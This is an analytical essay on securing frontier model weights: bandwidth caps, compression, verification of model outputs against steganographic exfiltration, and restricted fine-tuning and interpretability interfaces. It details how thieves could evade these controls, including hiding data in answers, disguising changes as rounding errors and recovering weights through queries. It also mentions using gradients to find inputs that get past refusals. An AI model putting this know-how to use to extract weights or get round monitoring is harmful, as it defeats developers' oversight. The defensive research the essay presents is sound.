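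Limits on outgoing data are hardest to reconcile with large results that people outside the environment need. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public set of sparse autoencoders and similar tools for studying the company's open Gemma 3 models. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data and training more than a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters would take up about 2 TB, compared with 54 GB for the largest model they were made to study. No limit was needed because anyone can download Gemma 3, but a developer that wanted to publish similar tools for a closed model might have to release more data than the model contains.

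A reviewer could approve such a release as an exception to the limit, but would have trouble checking it, because the tools consist of billions of numbers and a compressed model could be hidden among them. It would be safer for trusted staff to retrain the tools with code they had read, and release that version. This would double the computing bill for the final training, but nobody would have to inspect the numbers.

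### If dangerous models become small

RAND acknowledges that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A thief could take all of it in about 17 months at 400 KB an hour, or in three days using 50 accounts with monthly quotas.

The developer could tighten the limit in proportion to the model's size, but smaller models don't produce smaller research results. One per cent of 5 GB is 50 MB a year for the entire research staff, which isn't enough for one evaluation with 10,000 uncompressed answers. Thiergart and colleagues write in their draft standard that models must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the developer needs different controls.

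Some valuable sets of weights are already small. Companies often adapt a model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how the model behaves. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, one adapter can be 10 to 200 MB. A 100 MB adapter could leave through RAND's capped server in ten days and would use a tenth of one researcher's monthly quota. To use the adapter, a thief would also need the weights of the model it modifies, which anyone can download if that model is open.

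A thief might also distil a large model, which means training a small model to imitate it. Redwood Research considers this hard to hide, because it occupies many accelerators for a long time. That is convincing for machines that only answer customers' questions, but less so for a research cluster, where people train models every day and some have legitimate reasons to distil one. To catch this there, the security team would have to ask what each long training job was for, which an output limit alone doesn't require.

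### Why experts disagree about output limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would hardly restrict legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND doesn't give either side's reasons or say how many experts were on each.

One argument for a limit is that it relies on few assumptions. It can work without recognising stolen data, identifying the thief or preventing the break-in. If the equipment that enforces it is sound, it still works when an attacker controls every machine inside the environment. A 2024 Redwood Research post argues that such a limit is also relatively simple to enforce compared with other defences. The post gives about a 25 per cent chance that limits could cheaply stop any theft that doesn't involve physically entering the data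 centre, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. Its author disclaims expertise in security, and the figures are guesses about systems that serve customers rather than research environments.

Sceptics can answer that a limit depends on an accurate estimate of effective size, and that estimates have been falling. Nevo expects researchers to find more ways of getting a useful model out of less data. A single overlooked connection also defeats the limit. Even a perfect limit leaves an intruder free to use the model where it is, as Redwood Research points out, or to take things far smaller than the weights, such as the code and ideas behind them.

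The supporters have the better case on effectiveness as long as the limit is strict. If data equal to only 1 per cent of the weights' size can leave each year, even a thief who compresses the weights a hundredfold needs a year to take them, and one mistake in that time can expose the theft. The objection about overlooked connections is serious, but it applies to any defence that relies on a boundary, and testers can search for such connections.

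The argument about harm to research is more evenly balanced. Most evaluations and many interpretability experiments could work within a strict limit if the company first built good tools for summarising results inside the environment. Without those tools, researchers would lose days waiting for ordinary files. Even with them, work that produces large tables or trained neural networks would need other arrangements, such as RAND's isolated network.

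Experts may disagree partly because they are picturing different limits. RAND's own examples range from 3.5 GB a year for one server to 600 GB a year for 50 accounts, a factor of about 170, which is a bigger difference than the one between 16-fold and 100-fold compression. An expert picturing the lower limit could reasonably worry about research, while one picturing the higher limit could reasonably worry about theft. Before imposing any limit, a developer could resolve much of the argument for itself by measuring how much data its researchers take out in an ordinary month and how much of that anyone opens.

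## Output limits around a whole company's systems

A developer could also put one output limit around everything it runs, including the servers that answer customers. Researchers would keep working as they do now, and the limit would only have to stop a copy of the weights from leaving the company. This would disrupt research much less than a strict limit on each research environment. Whether it would protect the weights depends mainly on how much data has to leave each day to serve customers.

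### The controls Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. These controls limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests someone is taking a model. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, but it singled out the bandwidth limits as more specific to protecting weights because they take advantage of the weights' large size.

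Anthropic still expected to lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. The limits of May 2025 were presumably not that low. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic called the control experimental and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. It was also still working to reduce the exceptions to its security controls. Setting the limits immediately helped staff detect and respond to attacks, because they had to find out where data was leaving.

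It's unclear how far the limits have come down since. In February 2026 Anthropic no longer called them preliminary, but it claimed only that they make stealing multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The August 2026 risk report still lists them among ten controls, according to rud.is, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing from providers whose security is uneven. This matters for bandwidth limits because each new site adds connections they have to cover.

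Anthropic's descriptions of the controls don't include a rate in gigabytes per day, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The case for capping a whole company's output comes largely from Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 Redwood Research post on upload limits. He asked whether a developer could keep its total output below the size of the model and still serve its customers.

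His main estimate was that a developer's best model would generate, in total, not many more tokens than it has parameters. He reasoned that a company producing vastly more text than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training. The estimate is loose. He used the rule of thumb that efficient training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model that generated only as much text as it was trained on would already have produced about 20 times as many tokens as it has parameters. He thought the total could be ten or a hundred times the training text, or considerably less than the training text.

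Greenblatt illustrated the scale with an imagined GPT-6 that takes up 100 TB and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. He hoped that compression could reduce each token to a tenth of a bit:

8 billion books × 100,000 tokens × 0.1 bits ÷ 8 = 10 TB

All those books would come to a tenth of the size of the model, but only if they were compressed to about a tenth of a bit per token. At 2 bytes per token, roughly what it takes to store a token as a number, they would take up 1,600 TB, or sixteen times the size of the model. At 1 bit per token, they would be about the same size as the model. A colleague's tests with small models got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt doubted that the method would get below a tenth of a bit without further improvements.

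He later found the proposal somewhat less attractive because developers, particularly OpenAI, had started to favour smaller models. Newer models partly offset this by doing much of their reasoning in text that customers never need to receive. Large models have since become common again, but customer traffic has also grown.

### When customers receive as much data as the model contains

Roy Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, put rough numbers on the problem in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. He estimated that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A cap can't be lower than the traffic that customers need, so

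1 TB of weights ÷ 1 TB a day = 1 day

An attacker who could use the whole allowance would have the model by tomorrow.

Rinberg's traffic figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He converted this to 500 GB at 2 bytes per token, assumed that half was output, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much, which gives 1 TB a day. But a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, so his method should give 4 TB. Half is probably too high a share for output, however, because models read much more text than they write. If output is a tenth of the total, which a commenter on the post thought plausible, the estimate falls to 0.8 TB, close to his original 1 TB.

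The same commenter estimated that each large data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that frontier models take up 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed. On these estimates, a thief using all of one site's allowance would need between about two and a half hours and ten days to copy out a model.

The theft takes a full day only if the thief needs all 1,000 GB. If a compressed copy of 62.5 GB is enough, as in the earlier example, it takes an hour and a half. A cap of 1 TB a day is also 36,500 times RAND's suggested ceiling for a research environment.

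### Making the customers' text smaller

Rinberg proposed compressing text before it leaves, so that the company can lower the cap without sending its customers less. The best methods use a language model on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to identify the actual one. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the cost is

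bits for one token = −log₂ *p*

A token to which the model gave a 90 per cent probability takes about 0.15 bits to encode, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Better predictions therefore make the message shorter.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured several versions of this. For exact compression, they used real chatbot conversations and a 7-billion-parameter model with small adapters trained on particular topics. They also asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites. The last column of the table applies their ratios to Rinberg's 1 TB of text and 1 TB model.

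| What leaves the company | Size relative to the original | Time to send 1 TB under the lower cap |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed tokens | 1 | 1 day |
| Text compressed with gzip | 0.77 | 1.3 days |
| Text compressed with a general language model | 0.18 | 6 days |
| The same, with an adapter for the topic | 0.09 | 11 days |
| The shortest of ten brief rewrites, compressed | 0.034 | 29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 9 months to 4.6 years |

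Gzip did worse here than its usual one-third because the text had already been converted into token numbers, which are fairly compact. The adapters helped most with code, where they cut the ratio from 0.28 to 0.10. In practice the system has to choose an adapter itself, and it did nearly as well using only the customer's prompt, with an overall ratio of 0.10.

The last row describes a different kind of service. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the boundary, drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers them inside the boundary, and only those answers, ten bits in total, leave. Haiku then uses them to revise its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary because the machines inside can also run Haiku and generate the same ones.

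This let Haiku solve between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, depending on the test. Much of the improvement seems to have come from Haiku checking its own work, because it did about as well on several tests when it answered its own questions, and better on one set of competition problems. In the main experiment, Opus was also given the correct answer, which it would not have with a real customer. The last row describes a goal, since Rinberg wrote that the method is not ready for production.

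The exact methods are much closer to practical use, but they require the models on both sides to produce identical probabilities. Small numerical differences between machines can garble everything after the first mismatch. A company would also have to run a second model over every answer it sends.

If the company overcomes all this and lowers its cap to 90 GB a day, stealing the full 1 TB would take 11 days, but stealing the compressed 62.5 GB copy would still take only 17 hours. Compressing the weights may therefore offset roughly all the protection the company gains by compressing text.

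### Checking that the text came from the model

A company can also try to make most of the traffic it permits useless for stealing weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a customer-facing server and hides data in the wording of its answers. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography.

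Their defence relies on how a model chooses words. At each step it gives a probability to every possible token, and the server picks one using random numbers derived from a starting value, the seed. Someone who knows the prompt, the model and the seed can therefore work out what the server should have written. The check has three stages:

1. A trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server takes a random sample of these records and runs the same model on them.
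3. It compares each token with the one that the seed should have produced, and the security team investigates suspicious differences.

Honest servers don't match perfectly, because accelerators can add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In the experiments this left the correct token uncertain at about 2 per cent of positions. The checker has to accept any token that rounding could explain. If it would accept *a* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *a* bits, so

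most data that can hide in an answer = log₂ *a*₁ + log₂ *a*₂ + … + log₂ *a*ₙ

A position with only one acceptable token adds nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0.

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, 500 prompts from real conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. The researchers calculated the most data that any attack could hide in the answers, rather than simulating one particular attack. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the text could be stolen data, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200.

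The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. With 500-token answers, a 1 per cent rate would mean about five wrongly flagged tokens per answer, and a 0.01 per cent rate would mean about one in every twenty answers. Either rate would overwhelm a security team that investigated each flag, so a company needs a rule for combining flags.

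Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) developed such a rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They first tested the 2025 classifier on sequences of 250 answers, with an alarm raised at the first token it labelled dangerous. The alarm went off for at least 98 per cent of honest sequences and missed the simpler of two attacks every time. The 2025 paper had deliberately left open how to combine evidence, so this result points more to the need for a better rule than to a flaw in the basic idea.

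Their own method first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding. It then adds up evidence across answers and raises an alarm when such mismatches become too frequent. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent if the prompts and servers still resemble those used for calibration. In the test, the method caught the simpler attack in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and gave no false alarms.

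It did less well against an attacker who knew the seed and could make the changes look like rounding errors. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it never detected this attack, even at the highest rate tested, 0.0304 bits per token. At 2 bytes per token, Rinberg's 1 TB a day is 500 billion tokens, which could then carry

500 billion × 0.0304 bits ÷ 8 = 1.9 GB a day

Copying the full 1 TB would take about 17 months, and a 62.5 GB copy would take about a month, which is a large improvement on an hour and a half. The attacker would also have to control every server that answers customers and stay undetected through billions of answers, whereas each test ended after 250.

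The check also depends on a trustworthy log, an uncompromised checking server and a sample that the attacker can't predict. It covers only the model's answers, so a company still has to block or limit every other way data can leave its systems.

### Whether anyone would notice

A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected to the one-day estimate because someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. An attacker who fills the whole allowance with stolen data leaves no room for customers' answers. In the commenter's view, the important factors are how much spare capacity the cap allows for busy periods and how long an obvious attack can continue.

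Rinberg agreed that a thief would be unlikely to control all the traffic. If the thief could use only 10 per cent of it, the theft would take ten times as long. He defended the worst-case figure as a backstop that holds even when every alarm fails.

He distinguished thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before people can intervene, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives the security team time to find and stop it. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the end. In his view, an output limit turns a fast theft into an intermediate one, and monitoring then forces the thief to go slowly.

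This argument for company-wide caps is stronger than the one-day figure suggests, but it depends on how much spare capacity the cap leaves. Suppose customers need 1 TB a day and the company sets the cap at 1.5 TB to cope with busy days. A thief can then send 500 GB a day without displacing any answers, so the 62.5 GB copy takes only three hours. Rinberg suggested rules that allow short bursts but enforce a hard total for the day. These reduce the spare capacity but don't eliminate it, because a company can't predict its traffic exactly.

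Even slow theft can be harmful, because a model keeps its dangerous abilities after a better one comes out. A two-year-old model may be of little use to a rival company but still useful to someone who wants help with a weapon.

### Why the cap restrains a researcher so little

An attacker on a customer-facing server has to get data out through the customers' traffic. A researcher inside the company starts on a cluster where her own code can already read the weights, and her results leave by other routes.

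If one limit covers the whole company, the customers' traffic helps to hide hers. A 62.5 GB copy is about 6 per cent of a 1 TB daily allowance, which could easily be within normal day-to-day variation. The security team would do much better to count the research machines' traffic separately, since those machines don't serve customers and don't need the customers' allowance. But a strict limit on those machines would restrict the researchers after all.

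Checking outputs against the model doesn't help with research jobs either. A chatbot's answer can be compared with what the model should have produced, but nobody knows in advance what a new research program should return. The company could run the program a second time and compare the results, but if the program was written to copy the weights, both runs would produce the same copy and the check would pass. Rinberg and Karvonen acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which doesn't protect against a system that reveals weights as part of its intended behaviour.

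A cap at the outer edge also does not count transfers inside it, some of which are far larger than the model. The training checkpoint described earlier for a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 39 TB, so copying it to a second site under a limit of 1 TB a day would take 39 days. The company therefore has to put both sites inside the boundary or exempt the connection between them. Either way, the cap does not count a complete set of weights sent from one site to the other. It also does not count copies between training and evaluation clusters, backups, or weights that a researcher saves to shared storage for a colleague.

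Anthropic also offers its models through other companies' clouds, so releasing a finished model normally involves sending its complete weights to sites that those companies run. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access, but not bandwidth limits, though the list may be incomplete. If a partner's site has no bandwidth limit, the cap at Anthropic's own boundary does not protect the copy there.

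These transfers are legitimately large, so they need controls on where the weights may go. Anthropic has a control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Together with its rule that a second employee must approve access, this should stop a single person from sending a checkpoint to an unapproved location. Weights can still be copied between approved locations, so they are only as safe as the least protected approved location.

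Anthropic doesn't present its bandwidth controls as a defence against researchers with access to the weights. Since May 2025, its security standard has excluded these researchers from the threats it covers. When it announced the controls, the company listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as separate future work.

### Models kept for internal use

The arithmetic changes if a model has no customers. Anthropic has such a model, which it calls Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. Zvi describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as having no current plans to release it externally.

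The company can set the cap by what its own staff use, because customers don't need such a model's text and cloud partners don't need its weights. Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues in AI safety together received 5 GB a week from their requests and AI agents. At that rate, 1,000 employees would need about 36 GB a day, compared with the 1 TB a day that customers need. Compressing the text to 9 per cent of its size would reduce this to 3.2 GB a day. With a cap at that level, sending out 1 TB would take ten months, and sending out the 62.5 GB copy would take nearly three weeks. The estimate is rough because staff who run many agents at once would need more.

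The cap could be lower still if employees read the answers and stored the resulting code inside the boundary. Only finished results would then have to leave, so the company could use a limit close to RAND's 1 per cent a year. At that level, a cap around the whole system can replace separate limits on researchers, at least as protection against theft over the network, although the researchers' code could still read the weights.

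To get this benefit, the company has to keep the internal model on machines and networks separate from those that serve customers. Otherwise a copy could leave under the much larger output limit for customer traffic. For the same reason, having few users doesn't justify a lower cap on a model if a popular product uses the same weights. For example, a strict limit around the servers for the invitation-only Mythos 5 would not protect the identical weights on the Fable 5 servers.

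## Job interfaces that return results without exposing the weights

Even with a strict cap on outgoing data, the researcher's code can still read every weight. A restricted job interface prevents this by letting her choose only from a fixed set of operations. Code she can't change runs them, and she receives only the results.

RAND calls this "interface alternative A". The security team reviews every function that touches the weights and certifies that abusing it to extract all the weights would be difficult. Customers already use the simplest version, which accepts text and returns tokens or scores for possible next tokens. Most capability evaluations could use it too. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two more operations that only trusted researchers could call.

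### Fine-tuning through two operations

A language model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. In RAND's scheme, the researcher works with these lists directly:

1. She sends embeddings to the server, which runs them through every layer and returns the output of the last one. This is the forward pass.
2. On her own machine, she measures how far the output is from the one she wanted. She also calculates the gradient of this error at the last layer.
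3. She sends that gradient to the server, which works backwards through the layers and returns the gradient at the input. This is the backward pass, and it tells her how the error would change if each number in the embeddings changed slightly.

For example, a model might have a single weight, 3, which it multiplies by its input. A user sends 2 and receives 6. The user wanted 10 and measures the error as (output − 10)², which is 16. The gradient of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. The server multiplies this by the weight and returns −24, the gradient with respect to the input. Because this gradient is negative, a slightly larger input would reduce the error.

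With a real model, she could use these gradients to train a soft prompt, a short run of artificial embeddings that steers the model when placed before a user's text. She could also find which words in a question most affected the answer, or search for inputs that get past the model's refusals. Training a small classifier on the model's output requires only the forward pass.

The backward pass returns gradients for the inputs, but fine-tuning the model normally requires gradients for the weights. The server would have to calculate the weight gradients and apply the resulting changes without sending either out. RAND doesn't describe this step, but it would be a natural addition and would let the interface support most supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

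Most interpretability research would still be impossible, because the interface returns nothing from between the layers. An engineer could not inspect a fault in layer 61, and the script that measures each layer would not run. To test a new way of updating the weights, a researcher would have to ask someone to add it to the server.

RAND requires every interface to meet at least one of its alternative conditions, so an interface of this kind needs no output limit if the security team is satisfied with its functions. Without that limit, the functions have to protect the weights.

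### Why certification is hard

Reviewers have to consider everything a function could return over its lifetime to all of its users combined, not just whether it copies the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight by its index, or position in the model. A single weight is useless to a thief, but a program can call the function for each index in turn. At a million calls a second, it would read all 2.8 trillion weights of a model like Kimi K3 in 32 days.

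Adding a convenient option can make a safe function dangerous. Suppose the security team certifies a function that returns the average size of the weights in each of a model's 100 layers. Repeated calls return the same 100 numbers, so the function reveals almost nothing about the weights. Then a researcher asks for an option to choose which weights to average. If that option accepts a single weight, the function will return that weight's size.

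RAND's other example is a run with an arbitrary loss function that returns the loss. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. It usually measures the model's error, but it can legitimately include the weights too. One common version adds a penalty for large weights:

loss = error + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the researcher can write any loss formula, she can drop everything except one weight, and the loss she gets back is that weight squared. Anyone watching the interface would see a single number, as they would for every other training run.

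The company could avoid this by letting the loss depend only on the model's output, or by having the researcher calculate the loss on her own machine, as in RAND's two-operation scheme. The second option requires sending her the whole output. If she instead chose from a list of approved loss functions, the company could control both the formula and the output, but she would have to wait for approval to use a new loss.

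### What ordinary inputs and outputs reveal

An interface can leak weights even if none of its functions mentions them. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights:

output₁ = 2 × input₁ − 1 × input₂

output₂ = 0.5 × input₁ + 3 × input₂

The layer's weights form a table, or matrix, with the columns (2, 0.5) and (−1, 3). If someone sends the input (1, 0), the layer returns the first column, (2, 0.5). The input (0, 1) returns the second, so two ordinary requests reveal the entire layer. The backward pass reveals weights in a similar way. In the model with a single weight, the researcher sent −8 and received −24, so she could divide −24 by −8 to get the weight, 3.

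A full network is much harder to recover. Between its linear layers are nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output for the sum of two inputs is no longer the sum of their separate outputs. The effects of the layers also combine, so different weights can produce the same result. If two layers in a row each multiply by one weight and the output is six times the input, the weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Either pair would work equally well for a thief, but the thief would have to find trillions of weights that work together instead of solving for four.

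Researchers have recovered small ReLU networks by querying them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain why those methods did not scale to commercial language models. These models are far larger, have more complicated components and return numbers of limited precision. They also accept only tokens, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount and see how the output changes.

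RAND's operations for fine-tuning remove that last obstacle because they accept embeddings, which can take any value. The backward pass also returns gradients that an attacker would otherwise have to estimate. The model's size and complexity are still obstacles, so this doesn't show that a researcher could recover a frontier model, but the reviewers who certify the operations would have no proof that recovery is impossible.

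She would have enough data. If the last layer produces 8,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, the output for 88 million tokens contains as many bytes as the weights of Kimi K3, and a reinforcement learning project can easily use billions of tokens. The protection comes from the difficulty of the mathematics, which one good paper could reduce. RAND sensibly reserves these operations for trusted researchers.

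### The layer that outsiders recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using only the interface available to customers. This layer turns the model's final internal numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The recovered layer matched the original up to a change of coordinates, so it would not work directly with the rest of the model.

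The researchers also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of values that pass between its layers. This cost $200 to $800, depending on the version. They estimated that recovering the last layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another, but did not recover it, to protect the weights. OpenAI had permitted the work and confirmed that the measured widths were correct. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

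The stolen layer had little practical value. In a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer would hold 800 million weights, or 0.03 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to steal more than one layer.

The result matters more as a lesson about certification. The attack relied on two features that seemed harmless: customers could make particular tokens more or less likely, and they could see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The attack was about ten times cheaper with both features than with only one. A reviewer who approved each feature separately could easily have missed the effect of combining them.

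OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Other possible defences included adding noise to the scores and limiting how often a customer could adjust them. Each would make the interface less useful to legitimate users, some of whom relied on adjusting token probabilities to control the format of the model's answers.

The protection a rate limit gives also depends on what the interface returns. RAND suggests that with a limit of 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials, extracting a model would probably take months. As plain text, 100 tokens are about 400 bytes. If the interface also returned 2-byte scores for 100,000 possible tokens with each token of output, the same limit would allow 20 MB per second.

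Later theoretical work has looked at copying whole models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies efficient algorithms for copying models with a particular simple mathematical structure, including hidden Markov models, which early language software used. This is far from reading out the weights of a modern frontier model, but it helps reviewers understand which properties make a model easy to copy.

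### Interfaces that already exist

Several systems let people experiment on models that run on someone else's machines. In October 2025, the start-up Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* examines it as a possible template for AI companies. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic service that runs interpretability experiments written with its nnsight software.

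Two trials in 2026 each ran a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hides a running program from the machine's operator. In one, outside organisations tested a Google model, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In the other, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried more invasive audit tools on the open model GLM-5.1. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, published by Tinfoil, the company whose platform the trial used.

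| System | What users submit | What they get back | Does it keep the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Training examples, a loss function, questions for the model | The model's answers and the trained adapter | Users can't read them directly, but the models are open anyway |
| NDIF | A list of operations to insert into the model's calculations | Any values they marked for saving | No |
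| Google's trial | Confidential prompts and approved code | Results of the evaluation | Yes |
| Pour Demain's trial | Test data and code that both sides accept | Results that pass controls on exported data | The design does, though the trial used an open model |

Tinker comes closest to RAND's proposal for fine-tuning and supplies the missing step. Its server attaches a small adapter to the model. The user sends examples, the server runs the forward and backward passes, and a further command updates the adapter. Users can build most common training methods from these commands. Older fine-tuning services accepted the customer's data, but the provider chose the training algorithm.

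A company could copy this design for a closed model and keep the adapters on its own servers. The Redwood Research post offers a guess that 90 per cent of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers do it with scripts on machines that have access to the weights. It also suggests that most machine-learning research at these companies could be done without such access to their most powerful models, with interpretability as the main exception. These are the guesses of one informed person who had early access to the product, but they fit what fine-tuning jobs need.

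The gain could be large even if some people kept their old access. If nine-tenths of the 250 researchers with ordinary output at the invented laboratory moved to an interface like Tinker, the number of people who could read the weights would fall from 365 to 140. The company could also log every request, which it can't do reliably when researchers run the model with their own code.

Redwood Research warns that a researcher might still break into the servers behind the interface, or use permitted training commands to make the model misbehave in ways that monitors miss. The effect on speed is uncertain, because each training step has to cross the network, but the server can combine requests from many users who train adapters for the same model.

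### The trouble with looking between the layers

NDIF shows how an interface could support interpretability research, and why supporting it would make the weights difficult to hide. The nnsight software turns a researcher's code into a graph of operations and the points in the model where they should run. The server runs this graph together with the model. The researcher can read and change activations, calculate gradients and run training loops, using any of 217 basic PyTorch operations.

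A server can check a list of known operations much more easily than a free-form program. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's users, by contrast, can safely share one copy that is already loaded. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, experiments ran faster on the shared copy than on a dedicated machine when the model had at least 3 billion parameters. Researchers might therefore choose a restricted interface for its convenience.

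NDIF offers only open models, so it doesn't try to keep weights secret. Its users work on a copy of the parameters so that they don't disturb each other's experiments. NDIF's website lists model parameters among the things users can access.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies with closed models to adopt their approach. A company would have to remove the operations that return parameters, but I doubt this would be enough. If a user can set the input to one linear layer and save its output, the rest of the network no longer obscures that layer's weights, and they are as exposed as those of the layer with four weights. Interpretability researchers have good reasons to set a layer's input and to save its output.

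A company could reduce this leak by letting researchers record activations but not set them freely, though that would rule out many experiments on cause and effect. It could instead return only a score calculated on the server, such as how much a change to one activation altered the answer. NDIF already supports such calculations because they avoid slow transfers. A third option is to keep the interface flexible but add an output limit, which would slow down anyone who abused the interface. This option seems the most practical for exploratory work.

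### Audits by outsiders in 2026

The same problem arises when a company wants outsiders to examine its model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators could use some tools for studying a model's internals through an API, without direct access to its parameters. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use.

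In Google's trial, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, its PySyft software managed the submission, approval and running of each side's code inside the TEEs. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried a similar arrangement, but only with public material, including the old open model GPT-2.

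An ordinary API also hides the weights from an evaluator. Google's trial kept the evaluator's questions secret from the developer as well, which prevents the developer from training its model on the test. The trial also shows that a large developer will accept such an arrangement for a proprietary model, though Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. It doesn't show whether a company could safely let outsiders see the values passed between a model's layers.

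Pour Demain's trial gave deeper access to the model, with tools that could record activations, change them to steer the model, trace which experts handled a token and calculate gradients at the input. The trial ran these tools on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. With the tools attached, the TEE's protection added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time, compared with about 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use.

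Most of the extra time came from turning off a common shortcut, in which the main processor records a sequence of instructions once and the accelerator replays it for each token. The tools turn the replay off because they need to intervene at every layer. Without it, the two chips exchange many more messages, which the TEE has to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the replay only for the layers under study.

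Those percentages don't include the slowdown from the tools themselves. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds with neither the tools nor a TEE, 1.567 seconds with the tools alone, and 2.168 seconds with both, almost five times the original figure. An auditor running a few thousand questions could tolerate that slowdown. The bigger uncertainty for a closed model is how much an auditor could learn about the weights from the exported activations and gradients, which these timings don't measure.

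*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such audits. It would expose signals from inside the model but no raw parameters, and a separate system would control exports to limit how much anyone could extract. The paper describes the underlying trusted execution environment (TEE) technology as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

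### Putting the interface into hardware

Even a well-designed interface fails if an attacker takes control of the software that enforces it. At SL4, RAND therefore wants every connection between the protected machines and the outside world to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. This hardware would accept only simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train or fine-tune it.

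One of RAND's options for SL5 is to build a version of a hardware security module for AI. Banks and other organisations store cryptographic keys in these modules, which can sign or decrypt with a key but have no command for releasing it. RAND's version would hold the weights and allow only inference and fine-tuning. The hardware would restrict the loss function and other settings so that the requests expected over the device's lifetime would be too few to extract the weights.

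RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left major design questions open, such as how much freedom to allow in the loss function and how to stop gradients from revealing weights. Reviewers of a software interface must answer the same questions, which better hardware doesn't resolve.

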